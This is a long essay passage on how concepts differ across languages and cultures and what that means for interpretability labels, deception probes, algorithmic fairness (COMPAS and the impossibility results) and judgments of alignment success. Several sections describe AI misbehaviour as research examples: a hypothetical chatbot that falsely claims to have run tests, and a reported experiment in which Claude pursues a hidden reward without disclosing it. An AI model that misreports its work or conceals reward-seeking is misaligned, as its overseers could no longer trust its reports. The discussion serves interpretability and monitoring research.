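*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) shows that a concept that a model uses across languages can still be the wrong one for their speakers. It compared moral judgments in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The judgments varied by language, but the reasoning behind them varied much less. Utilitarian reasoning dominated in five of the six languages, and the values associated with each language rarely matched those measured among its speakers. A bribery detector might likewise give consistent results in Hindi and Arabic because it applied the same foreign idea of a bribe to both.

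### How to tell the explanations apart

A better experiment would vary the language of a text separately from its content. Researchers could collect text written in Korean by Koreans and in Spanish by Mexicans, remove as much translated and imported material as possible, and translate each collection into the other language. They would train several models from scratch on each of the four collections, using different architectures but the same amount of text. People from both countries would choose the test items, including physical objects, family relations, moral terms and words that are hard to translate.

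Researchers could train one model on Korean writing, a second on the same writing translated into Spanish, and a third on Mexican writing translated into Korean. If the first model's concepts matched the second's more closely than the third's, content would matter more than language. If the models' concepts of stones and dogs still matched after a complete change of content but their concepts of bribes did not, the natural abstraction hypothesis would hold for objects and fail for at least some moral terms. If their concepts of bribes matched too, both societies would share the concept. That would not show that every possible mind would form it, but engineers in Bengaluru and Stockholm don't need it to be that universal.

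The researchers could measure the effect of overlapping data by adding the same documents to both original collections in increasing amounts, as Li and colleagues did on a smaller scale. If agreement started near the chance score and rose steeply as they added documents, the shared documents would probably be the cause. Shared documents could not be the main explanation if agreement was already high without them.

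Neighbour scores alone would not be enough. *Convergence Without Understanding* tested 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that models with similar representations did not necessarily reason alike. The researchers should therefore also build a bribery alarm for one model, transfer it to another, and have people from both countries check the results. A useful test case would be a Korean wedding, where guests customarily give cash in envelopes.

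Translation would be the weak point of this design. A translation program trained on both languages may replace a Korean idea with its nearest Mexican equivalent, which would make the models look more alike than the two societies are. Human translators do this too, but they can add a note where no equivalent exists. The researchers could estimate the distortion by translating some of the text back into the original language and asking its writers what changed.

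## Human categories that vary by language, and the labels interpretability uses

Even if models in Bengaluru and Stockholm form the same concept of a bribe, an engineer still has to recognize it in a mass of numbers and describe it in a particular language, and languages group things differently. English has one word, "uncle", where Mandarin has separate words for a father's older brother, a father's younger brother and a mother's brother.

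Linguistic relativity is the idea that people's language influences how they think. In its strong form, called linguistic determinism, the categories of a language limit what its speakers can think. In its weak form, they only make some distinctions easier to notice or remember. Few linguists still accept the strong form, and English speakers can quickly understand the three kinds of uncle even though English has one word for all of them. If the strong form were true, interpretability researchers might be unable to recognize a feature that their language has no word for. If only the weak form is true, they could recognize it, but they might overlook it or mislabel it as something similar.

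### What colour words show

Colour is the best-studied case, because experimenters can show everyone the same samples. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued in *Basic Color Terms* that languages base their main colour words on a small shared set of categories and add them in a roughly fixed order, starting with dark and light, then red. Critics pointed out that they had tested speakers of only 20 languages, most of whom lived near San Francisco and also knew English. The World Color Survey answered this objection. According to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*, its researchers asked speakers of 110 unwritten languages, an average of 24 per language, to name 330 colour chips one at a time. The languages had very different numbers of colour words, but their categories tended to cluster around the same colours.

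Words also affect how well people tell colours apart. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes a memory test in which people see a colour briefly and then pick it out from a pair. English speakers do better when one of the pair is green and the other blue than when both are green. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better when the two colours belong to different Berinmo categories.

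Jonathan Winawer and colleagues reported the best-known experiment in 2007. Russian has no single word for blue, so speakers must choose between "goluboy" (light blue) and "siniy" (dark blue). Participants saw three blue squares and picked which of the lower two matched the top one. Russian speakers were faster when the lower two had different Russian names, while English speakers had no such advantage. *Language and Color Perception* notes that a verbal distraction disrupted the Russian speakers' advantage but a spatial one did not. This counts against the strong form of relativity, because a verbal distraction should make little difference if Russian had permanently altered how its speakers see. Even the weaker effect may be fragile, since Jasna Martinovic and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 and concluded that language has only a limited influence on how people discriminate colours.

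Something similar happens in artificial networks. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compares Russian and English versions of a network designed to imitate regions of the brain. Shades of blue produced more distinct activity in the Russian version, with an average dissimilarity of 11.93 against 7.92 in the English one. For shades of green, which both languages cover with one word, the figures were almost the same (7.08 and 7.05). These networks are very unlike chatbots, but they show how words can make some representations more distinct while barely changing others.

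Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a single trade-off explains both what colour vocabularies share and how they differ. An efficient vocabulary minimizes this quantity:

complexity − β × accuracy

Complexity is the amount of information that a word carries about the shade the speaker has in mind. If a language divides all shades equally between two words, with no overlap, its complexity is 1 bit. With four words it is 2 bits, and with eight it is 3. Accuracy is how much the word tells a listener about the colour, and β sets how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the survey's languages were close to the most efficient systems possible, but at different values of β. A language with four colour words can therefore be as efficient as one with eleven.

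How languages reach this balance is less clear. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute over whether learning a language favours only simple vocabularies or informative ones as well. But the balance doesn't seem to require a human brain. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021), networks trained to play a colour-discrimination game developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This result depended on the networks having to communicate in discrete symbols.

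People who label the inside of a model also use discrete symbols for something continuous, so they face a similar trade-off. "Dishonesty" is easier to remember, but "understating one's own work to a superior" is more informative. Someone has to decide how much detail the reader needs before efficiency can determine which label is better.

Speakers of the same language can differ in how they categorize things. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that the average speaker of Hadzane, the language of a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, could name only about half of 23 coloured tiles. Each tile received 8.1 different names on average. Even so, 74% of the groups of tiles that one person gave the same name fell within a single category found in other world languages. *The color communication game* (Brown and Lindsey, 2023) also describes clear differences among speakers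 of the same language. Hiring one annotator per country would therefore miss much of the variation.

### Emotions

In 2019 Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to emotion words in 2,474 languages. They looked for single words that cover two concepts. For example, the Persian word "ænduh" can mean grief or regret, while in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, "dard" can mean grief or anxiety. For each of 20 language families, they built a network of such links among 24 emotion concepts, and then they compared the networks.

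The links between emotion words varied a good deal across language families. Surprise was close to fear in Austronesian languages but closer to hope and wanting in the Tai-Kadai family, which includes Thai. Geographically closer families tended to have more similar networks. In all the families, though, the words separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones and calm states from agitated ones.

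People who use one word for two feelings may still distinguish them, just as English speakers don't confuse a light suitcase with a light room. The study may also have underestimated the variation, because its word lists linked words to concepts with standard English names. An emotion without an English name had little chance of appearing.

Even so, it gives some support to Schmer-Galunder's complaint about software that identifies emotions from faces. Much of this software relies on the psychologist Paul Ekman's list of six basic emotions, which Schmer-Galunder regards as Western folk categories rather than universal ones. The question of whether emotion categories are universal also arises when researchers look for emotions inside a model. Anthropic's researchers found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence what it writes, according to the Transformer Circuits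 Thread. The representations have this influence whatever researchers call them, but another language might have a better name for them.

### When a falsehood counts as a lie

To study how people classify lies, researchers describe what someone said and ask whether it was a lie and whether it was wrong, since they can't show people a lie the way they can show them a colour chip. In 1997 Kang Lee and colleagues told such stories to 120 Chinese and 108 Canadian children aged 7 to 11. In some, a child did a good deed and then denied it when a teacher asked. The Chinese children judged this denial less harshly than the Canadian children did, and the difference grew with age. Both groups condemned a child who lied to hide a misdeed.

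Genyue Fu and colleagues found in 2001 that the groups differed in their concept of a lie as well as in when they thought lying was acceptable. Canadian adults classed denying one's own good deed as a lie, and Chinese adults did not.

Other comparisons have found less disagreement. In 2021 Louisa Reins and colleagues asked 255 people in Russia and 300 in the United Kingdom about indirect deception, such as misleading someone with a true statement or a gesture. The two groups gave very similar answers, and both accepted that a person can lie without saying anything false. Russian and English speakers divide up blue differently but seem largely to agree about lying, so a difference in one part of the vocabulary is poor evidence of a difference in another.

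"Harm" and "respect" cause similar problems. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked 360 people in Brazil and the United States about acts that were offensive but hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dead pet dog. Whether people condemned these acts depended more on their social class than on their country, so two annotators from the same city might disagree about which answers are "harmful". Respect can depend on grammar. Korean verb endings mark the speaker's relation to the listener, so a single syllable can make a friendly answer rude. A feature that researchers label "respectful tone" after reading only English examples may not respond to that syllable.

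### From activity to a written label

A common way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each pattern of a model's activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. It learns these items by trying to reproduce the activity, without anyone telling it what they mean. The whole process runs as follows:

| Step | What happens | What people or models supply |
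|---|---|---|
| Record | The model reads many texts, and researchers save its activity | The choice of texts |
| Decompose | The autoencoder finds features that reproduce the activity | The size of the dictionary, but no words |
| Collect | A program lists the passages that activate a feature most strongly | Nothing |
| Label | A person or a language model reads the passages and describes what they have in common | The category, in the reader's own language |
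| Check | Someone uses the label to predict which new passages will activate the feature | An understanding of what the label covers |

Suppose a feature is active when a guest praises a burnt dinner, when a shop assistant says a coat suits a customer, and when an exhausted colleague says helping was no trouble. An English-speaking model might label it "insincerity". A Japanese researcher might choose "tatemae", the face people show in public as opposed to what they privately feel, and a diplomat might choose "tact". All three labels could be equally good for predicting which new passages activate the feature, so testing those predictions would not show which label is best. But an engineer who sees "insincerity" on a monitoring screen will probably treat it as a fault, while one who sees "tact" may not.

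Some methods avoid training a dictionary or collecting labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons in open models as detectors. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, based partly on the passages that activated them and partly on automated descriptions. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This approach doesn't need annotators, but somebody still has to describe what to look for, and a description of "harmful text" uses a category just as an annotator's label does.

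### A deception detector with two sets of labels

Researchers can also choose a category first and then train a detector for it. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds up the results and flags the category if the total is above a threshold. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on examples that people have labelled as, for instance, deceptive or not.

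Suppose teams in Toronto and Hangzhou both label 1,000 replies from the same chatbot. In 400 the chatbot tells the truth. In 300 it claims to have run a test that it never ran. In the other 300 it has written most of a user's report but modestly says that the user did nearly all the work. The Toronto team labels all 600 falsehoods as deception. The Hangzhou team considers the modest replies good manners and labels only the 300 false claims about tests. (Real teams would also disagree among themselves.)

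If the chatbot's activity differs clearly among the three kinds of reply, each team can train a probe that matches its own labels perfectly. Each probe will match the other team's labels on 700 of the 1,000 replies. Papers from both cities could correctly report 100% accuracy on "deception".

The difference could be much larger in use. Suppose 10,000 replies include 9,000 true ones, 100 false claims about tests and 900 falsehoods told out of modesty. Both probes flag all 100 false claims about tests, but Toronto's also flags the 900 modest falsehoods, for a total of 1,000 alarms. Toronto's engineers consider those 900 replies deceptive and say Hangzhou's probe misses them. Hangzhou's engineers consider them false alarms that will waste most of the Toronto engineers' time.

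As in preference training, pooling the labels would only hide the disagreement. If 60% of the labels on modest replies came from Toronto, a well-calibrated probe would give each reply a 60% chance of being deceptive, so with a 50% threshold it would flag them all. If Toronto's share fell to 40%, it would flag none.

A better approach is to ask narrower questions: whether the statement is false, whether the model had information showing that it was false, and who stands to gain from it. The teams could then share the answers and each decide which ones should trigger an alarm. Even these questions carry some assumptions. Eve Danziger's research among speakers of Mopan, a Mayan language, suggests that they may call a false statement a lie even if the speaker believed it, which would make the second question less important to them. And if the model's activity were the same for modesty as for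 fraud, no choice of labels would let the Hangzhou team build the detector it wanted from that activity.

### What changing a feature can settle

A defender of neutrality can reply that a label is only a name. If researchers suppress feature 4,182 and the chatbot stops claiming to have run tests, the result is the same whether they call the feature "deception" or 4,182. Experiments like this are among the best evidence that a feature does something, and researchers can carry them out without agreeing on a name. A May note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour. Those connections are numbers, and translating the label doesn't change them.

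Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a test whose result is as culture-neutral as any, because everyone can agree on which numbers are odd. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a hidden instruction showed that only even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then used a tool that describes the model's activity in words and can turn words back into activity. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

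"Less deceptive" is harder to measure than "odd". If suppressing a feature ended the modest replies but left the false claims about tests, the Toronto team would report a partial success, while the Hangzhou team would say the chatbot had become ruder and no more honest. Like the two CoinRun teams, they would agree on what had happened but not on whether it was a success.

Labels can also affect which behaviour researchers examine. A team that calls a feature "deception" will probably check whether suppressing it reduces false claims, while a team that calls it "tact" might check how suppressing it changes the way the chatbot comforts the bereaved. The feature may affect both, but each team would find only the effect it looked for. Researchers could reduce this risk by running the altered model on a broad set of ordinary requests and recording every change before naming the feature, although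 someone would still have to choose the requests.

Causal tests are also less conclusive than the argument implies. In another experiment, Claude was going to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of its activity to mention a mouse instead. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. This partial effect shows that the description captured something that influences the model, but other descriptions might capture it as well or better.

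### Translating activity into text

Vocabulary matters more when an interpretability tool's output is text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain a network's mechanisms completely to work that can help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Translating internal activity into text has proved more tractable than a complete explanation, and Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools, although Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

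The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built has two parts. The first turns a pattern of activity into a short written explanation, and the second tries to recreate the activity from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for recreating the activity accurately:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error / total variation in the activity)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average pattern every time, and 1 is perfect. The tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score is a useful check on the explanations because one that sounds plausible but leaves out most of what the activity contains will score badly. Nobody has to agree with an explanation, or even read it, to calculate its score.

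Before the main training, both parts learned from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and the style of those summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, persisted to the end. The way the summaries classified things may have persisted too, though the researchers did not test this. They found that translating the finished explanations into French reduced the score only slightly, which suggests that the information is mostly in the meaning rather than the English wording. But a French translation cannot restore a distinction that the English explanation left out, and French is closely related to English. A stronger test would start the training from summaries by Korean or Yoruba writers and compare the resulting explanations of the same activity.

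The explanations can also be wrong about details. The tool's explanation of a text about Korean historical records included a false claim that the text mentioned a source called the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Claims about the general theme were more reliable. This makes it harder to use the explanations to distinguish modesty from fraud, since both have the theme of saying something untrue and differ in the details.

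Outside evidence can sometimes settle whether an explanation is right. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, an error that engineers anywhere could have checked.

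No record shows whether a model is "deceiving" a user or "sparing their feelings". A monitor that searches explanations for the first phrase may miss the second, even when the model's activity is much the same. If a company keeps the original activity as well as the explanations, people who use other words can translate the activity again.

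## How algorithmic fairness turned out to involve value choices

The Toronto and Hangzhou teams disagreed about what to count as deception. People can also disagree about whether a system does its job properly even when they agree on what it should predict and on every number in its results. This happened in 2016 in research on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat different groups of people fairly. Many researchers hoped to define fairness mathematically and build it into their systems. They found that several reasonable definitions conflict, and that they could not choose among them using mathematics alone.

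### One score, two verdicts

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based partly on a questionnaire. The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as "higher risk" and gives these results:

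| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Had no new arrest, but a higher-risk rating | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Had a new arrest, but a low-risk rating | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk rating and a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the program was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It defended the program using the measure in the last row, by which a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. It called the difference in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different scores.

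Both measures count the same 805 black defendants, who were rated higher risk but had no new arrest. ProPublica divided that number by all black defendants with no new arrest, which gives 45%. Northpointe's measure divides it by all black defendants rated higher risk, which gives 37%. For white defendants the figures are 23% and 41%, so they did slightly worse on Northpointe's measure. The two measures are easy to confuse. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica itself wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", but 45% is the figure for black defendants with no new arrest. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

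*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its dataset had raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The figures in the first and last rows are therefore probably too high, but the error hardly affects the middle rows, on which ProPublica's case depended.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that better engineering could not have removed the conflict. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members who will reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those reoffenders whom the program rates as low risk. In a group of N people, the program therefore correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N people.

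Let PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who do reoffend. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV false ones, so:

false flags = (1 − FNR) × p × N × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate, FPR, is the number of false flags divided by the (1 − p) × N people who will not reoffend. N cancels out, leaving:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a program that predicts reoffending with the same positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who reoffend) and the same false negative rate (the share of reoffenders it misses) for both groups must have different false positive rates. Suppose there are 2,000 people in each group, the predictive value is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.3. With a base rate of 0.5, 1,000 people reoffend and the program flags 700 of them. Those 700 are 80% of everyone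 it flags, so it also flags 175 of the 1,000 who don't reoffend, or 17.5%. With a base rate of 0.2, 400 people reoffend and the program flags 280 of them. It also flags 70 of the other 1,600, or about 4.4%. Someone who doesn't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, although the program's flags are correct equally often and it misses the same share of reoffenders in both.

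By the same calculation, COMPAS's false positive rates in Broward County would still have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants if its predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, at the levels ProPublica found for all defendants together.

Someone could equalize the errors instead. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. The predictive value then rose to 69% for black defendants and stayed at 59% for white ones, so a higher-risk rating no longer meant the same thing for everyone. (Broward County changed nothing in response to any of this.)

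Four groups of researchers reached the impossibility independently. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a version for probability scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their first condition is that scores match actual reoffending rates within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend also have the same average score across groups. No score can meet all three conditions unless both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

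The core of the argument fits in a few lines. Let a be the average score of reoffenders and b the average score of everyone else. If the scores are accurate within a group, its average score equals its base rate:

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Rearranging gives p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − a). If a and b are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where a is 1 and b is 0. The proof does not assume that a computer makes the predictions, so a judge who estimates risks by intuition faces the same limit.

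### What the theorem leaves open

A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could check this algebra and agree on every line, so the theorem is as culture-neutral as the certificates for image classifiers. But a court that uses risk scores has to accept some inequality, and it can't use the algebra to decide which kind is preferable. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend a definition of fairness, which Chouldechova calls "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

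The choice depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. If a judge detains them, a false positive means a harmless person loses their freedom. But some American courts use scores to decide who gets help in staying out of trouble. There, a false positive means someone gets help they didn't need, while a false negative means someone who needed help gets none. The same errors could count as bias against black defendants in the first case and bias in their favour in the second.

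People also disagree about how bad each error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, so judging these tools involves inductive risk.

Even the base rate depends on a choice. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted new arrests, because nobody has a record of every crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct. The identity holds whether p is the rate of arrests or of crimes, but the two rates may differ, so someone has to decide whether arrests are a good enough substitute for crimes.

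### Fairness outside the software

All these measures describe a program's output. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness is a property of courts and employers, not of the tools they use. Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore its surroundings, a habit called abstraction. The paper calls applying this habit to fairness an "abstraction error".

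A judge sees a risk score as a recommendation and may ignore it, so a program with equal error rates can still lead to unequal error rates in court. Suppose a program wrongly flags 20% of harmless defendants in each of two groups. If judges detain everyone it flags in one group but release half of those it flags in the other, they needlessly detain 20% of harmless defendants in the first group and 10% in the second.

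Programmers also value code they can reuse anywhere, so they tend to write one definition of fairness and apply it to loans, hiring and bail. But an employer screening applications might worry most about rejecting good candidates, since a bad one who gets through will still face an interview, while a criminal court might worry most about locking up harmless people. Selbst and colleagues warn that even two courts may have different concerns.

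Researchers can fix some of these errors by measuring more. They could count detentions instead of scores, and the identity would apply to detentions too. Other errors are harder to fix this way because fairness can depend on how someone reached a decision. Firing a worker because of her race is illegal in the United States, while firing her for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same, so a measure that compares only outcomes can't distinguish the two.

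### Fairness research in India

India is a good test of whether fairness methods work in another society. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalized Indian communities. Most fairness research had compared races or genders. In India, caste and religion also matter a great deal, and the clues to a person's group are different. American zip codes can reveal race because of past segregation, but many Indian ones contain both slums and expensive houses. Surnames often reveal caste or religion. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but that in a village its owner may be the richest person there.

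The data were also unreliable in ways that fairness measures don't account for. These measures treat each record as describing one person, but many Indian women borrow phones, and male heads of household often answer surveys for them. Some women took out loans in the names of male relatives to avoid bias in credit scoring, then repaid them. A lender's records would attribute those repayments to men, so anyone who used the records to compare men and women would get the wrong answer, whichever fairness measure they chose. Police stations in eight Indian states used a face recognition service whose makers had retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars, who are mostly fair-skinned and don't look much like the population as a whole.

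The usual remedies didn't fit India either, because popular fairness methods such as equalizing error rates draw on American legal ideas. Nearly all the interviewees brought up reservations, the quotas that India's constitution allows for Dalits, Adivasis (indigenous peoples) and other disadvantaged groups. These cover between 30% and 80% of places, depending on the policy, while the US Supreme Court has banned various kinds of quota. A quota concerns the share of places a group receives, so the closest mathematical measure is statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates. Chouldechova had set that measure aside as hard to justify for predicting crime. An Indian engineer and an American one could therefore accept the same theorem but choose different sides of the trade-off because they follow their own countries' laws.

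Sambasivan and colleagues chose people who knew the failures well, so their interviews can't show how common each failure is. Their examples differ in what they imply about culture-neutrality. A loan recorded under the wrong name is a mistake by anyone's standards, and a visiting engineer could learn to look for it. The meaning of a surname is a local fact that the engineer could also learn. Whether a quota is a just remedy for centuries of subordination is a question of values that the engineer couldn't settle by learning more about India.

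Later work suggests that the methods can be used in other cultures once someone supplies the right groups. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They identified the religion or caste in each story by hand and compared the totals with official population figures. The dominant groups were heavily overrepresented, and asking for "a different" story helped only inconsistently. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports a similar skew towards dominant castes in DeepSeek V3 and describes its method for reducing such bias in language models as "constitutional alignment". Counting castes is no harder in principle than counting races, but Seth and colleagues still had to choose a standard. They used each group's share of the population, while someone else might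 want every group to appear equally often, or the smallest groups to appear more often than their share.

### What researchers have found since

The impossibility is less severe in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that if people accept small differences between groups, many models can satisfy criteria that seem incompatible. This is consistent with the theorem. If base rates are 0.30 and 0.33, and the predictive value and false negative rate are 0.8 and 0.3 as before, the false positive rates are 7.5% and 8.6%. A regulator who tolerates a gap of two percentage points does not have to give up any of the criteria. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the gap was 13 points. Deciding how large a gap to tolerate is also a value judgment, but it is easier to compromise on than a choice between two principles.

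Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much unfairness there is to distribute. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is accurate on average at every level, a weighted sum of the violations of Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions equals:

mean squared error × (group's share of those with the outcome − its share of those without it)

In ProPublica's figures for black and white defendants, black defendants were 66.3% of those with a new arrest and 54.7% of those without one, a difference of 0.116. If a score had a mean squared error of 0.2, its fairness violations would total about 0.023. Halving the error would halve that total, whereas a change that left the error the same could only move unfairness from one condition to another. So people who disagree about fairness all have a reason to want better predictions. However, the total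 lets violations in opposite directions cancel, which people harmed by either might not accept. Elzayn and Goldin also show that the impossibility need not hold when the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no.

The theorem treats base rates as fixed, but people may change their behaviour in response to a rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a rule can then achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive value, even when the groups start from quite different circumstances. With imperfect predictions, this requires the groups to end up with the same base rate, because Chouldechova's identity still applies.

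*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass any finite checklist of fairness criteria and still fail another one. Suppose everyone in one group has a risk score of 5, while half of the other group score 1 and half score 9. The system passes a criterion that compares average scores but fails one that compares how many people score above 8. The theorem is correct, but it counts any statistical difference between groups as a possible violation. If the data included shoe sizes, a criterion that compared them could fail too, and hardly anyone would call that unfair. Someone still has to decide which of the endless possible criteria matter.

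### How far the precedent reaches

The fairness theorems apply directly to some alignment tools. Suppose a developer uses a filter to block harmful requests, and 10% of requests in one language are harmful but only 1% in another. If, in both languages, 80% of the requests the filter blocks are harmful and it misses 30% of harmful requests, it will block 1.9% of harmless requests in the first language and 0.18% in the second, a difference of about eleven times. A monitor for deception would have the same problem if a model deceived people more often in some languages than in others.

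This problem concerns fairness between groups of users, however, and the analogy is more interesting if other alignment properties also have reasonable definitions that conflict. Combining raters' preferences is the clearest case, since majority rule and the Borda count can choose different answers from the same votes. This conflict disappears when all the raters agree, just as the fairness conflict disappears when base rates are equal.

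Robustness offers a weaker parallel to fairness. Tramèr and colleagues used altered digits to show that a classifier can't keep its answer under every change within a large bound and still match what people see, if some of those changes turn one digit into another. But people can usually settle that conflict by looking at the digits and choosing a smaller bound, without having to decide whose interests matter more.

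*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) argues that technical work on both fairness and catastrophic risk has run into the limits of formal definitions. Its example is a dispute over the safety of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs. People of colour made up 40% of the false matches, and the ACLU called the service unsafe for police use. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for such a serious task.

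As with COMPAS, the two sides judged one system by different standards. But nobody proved that the standards conflict, and a higher threshold might have partly satisfied both. The dispute was also partly factual, because it matters which threshold police officers actually use. The case shows that "safe" is vague, which is a weaker result than an impossibility theorem.

Goal misgeneralization fits the pattern least well. Definitions of fairness conflict because no imperfect score can satisfy them all when base rates differ. Observers can also disagree about whether an agent that runs past the coin is pursuing another goal or merely reacting to its surroundings, because they start with different lists of possible goals. But an agent that reliably fetches the coin in new levels would satisfy all of these observers.

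The two fields also start from different kinds of concept. Fairness was a moral idea before anyone wrote a formula for it, so a critic can always ask whether the formula captures what people meant. "Fetch the coin" has no such history, and a team doesn't need a theory of justice to check whether an agent has done it. But if a developer tells a model to be harmless, or to treat its users with respect, the critic's question applies again, and the developer may discover that two reasonable tests of harmlessness can't both be satisfied.

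Fairness is only one precedent, and people cite it because it turned out to involve value choices. It is better evidence that some technical definitions conceal a choice of values than that most do. But the lack of a similar theorem about alignment is not very reassuring. According to Smola and Smola, researchers studying educational and employment tests had shown by the 1970s that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at once. Courts were already using COMPAS when computer scientists proved much the same thing again.

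## Judging whether an alignment method has succeeded

Even when a developer has settled on one definition of success and nobody disputes the test results, someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough, because a model can pass every test and fail later. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s that this kind of decision depends on values as well as statistics.

### How strong the evidence has to be

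Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses, which is part of their work as scientists. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so whoever accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer must be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thought most other objections to value-free science were too weak, including the objection that values influence the choice of problems.

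For an AI developer, the hypothesis might be that a model is not seriously misaligned. Let p be the probability that it is, M the cost of a miss (releasing a misaligned model) and F the cost of a false alarm (withholding a sound one). Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × M, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The developer should therefore withhold it when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

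If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for withholding the model is a 1% risk. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Two teams with these views could run the same tests, agree that the risk is 4%, and make opposite decisions without either misreading the evidence. More testing would settle their dispute only if it moved the estimate below 1% or above 10%. They don't need to agree on an exact ratio, though, because at a risk of 4% anyone who thinks a miss is more than 24 times as bad as a false alarm should withhold the model.

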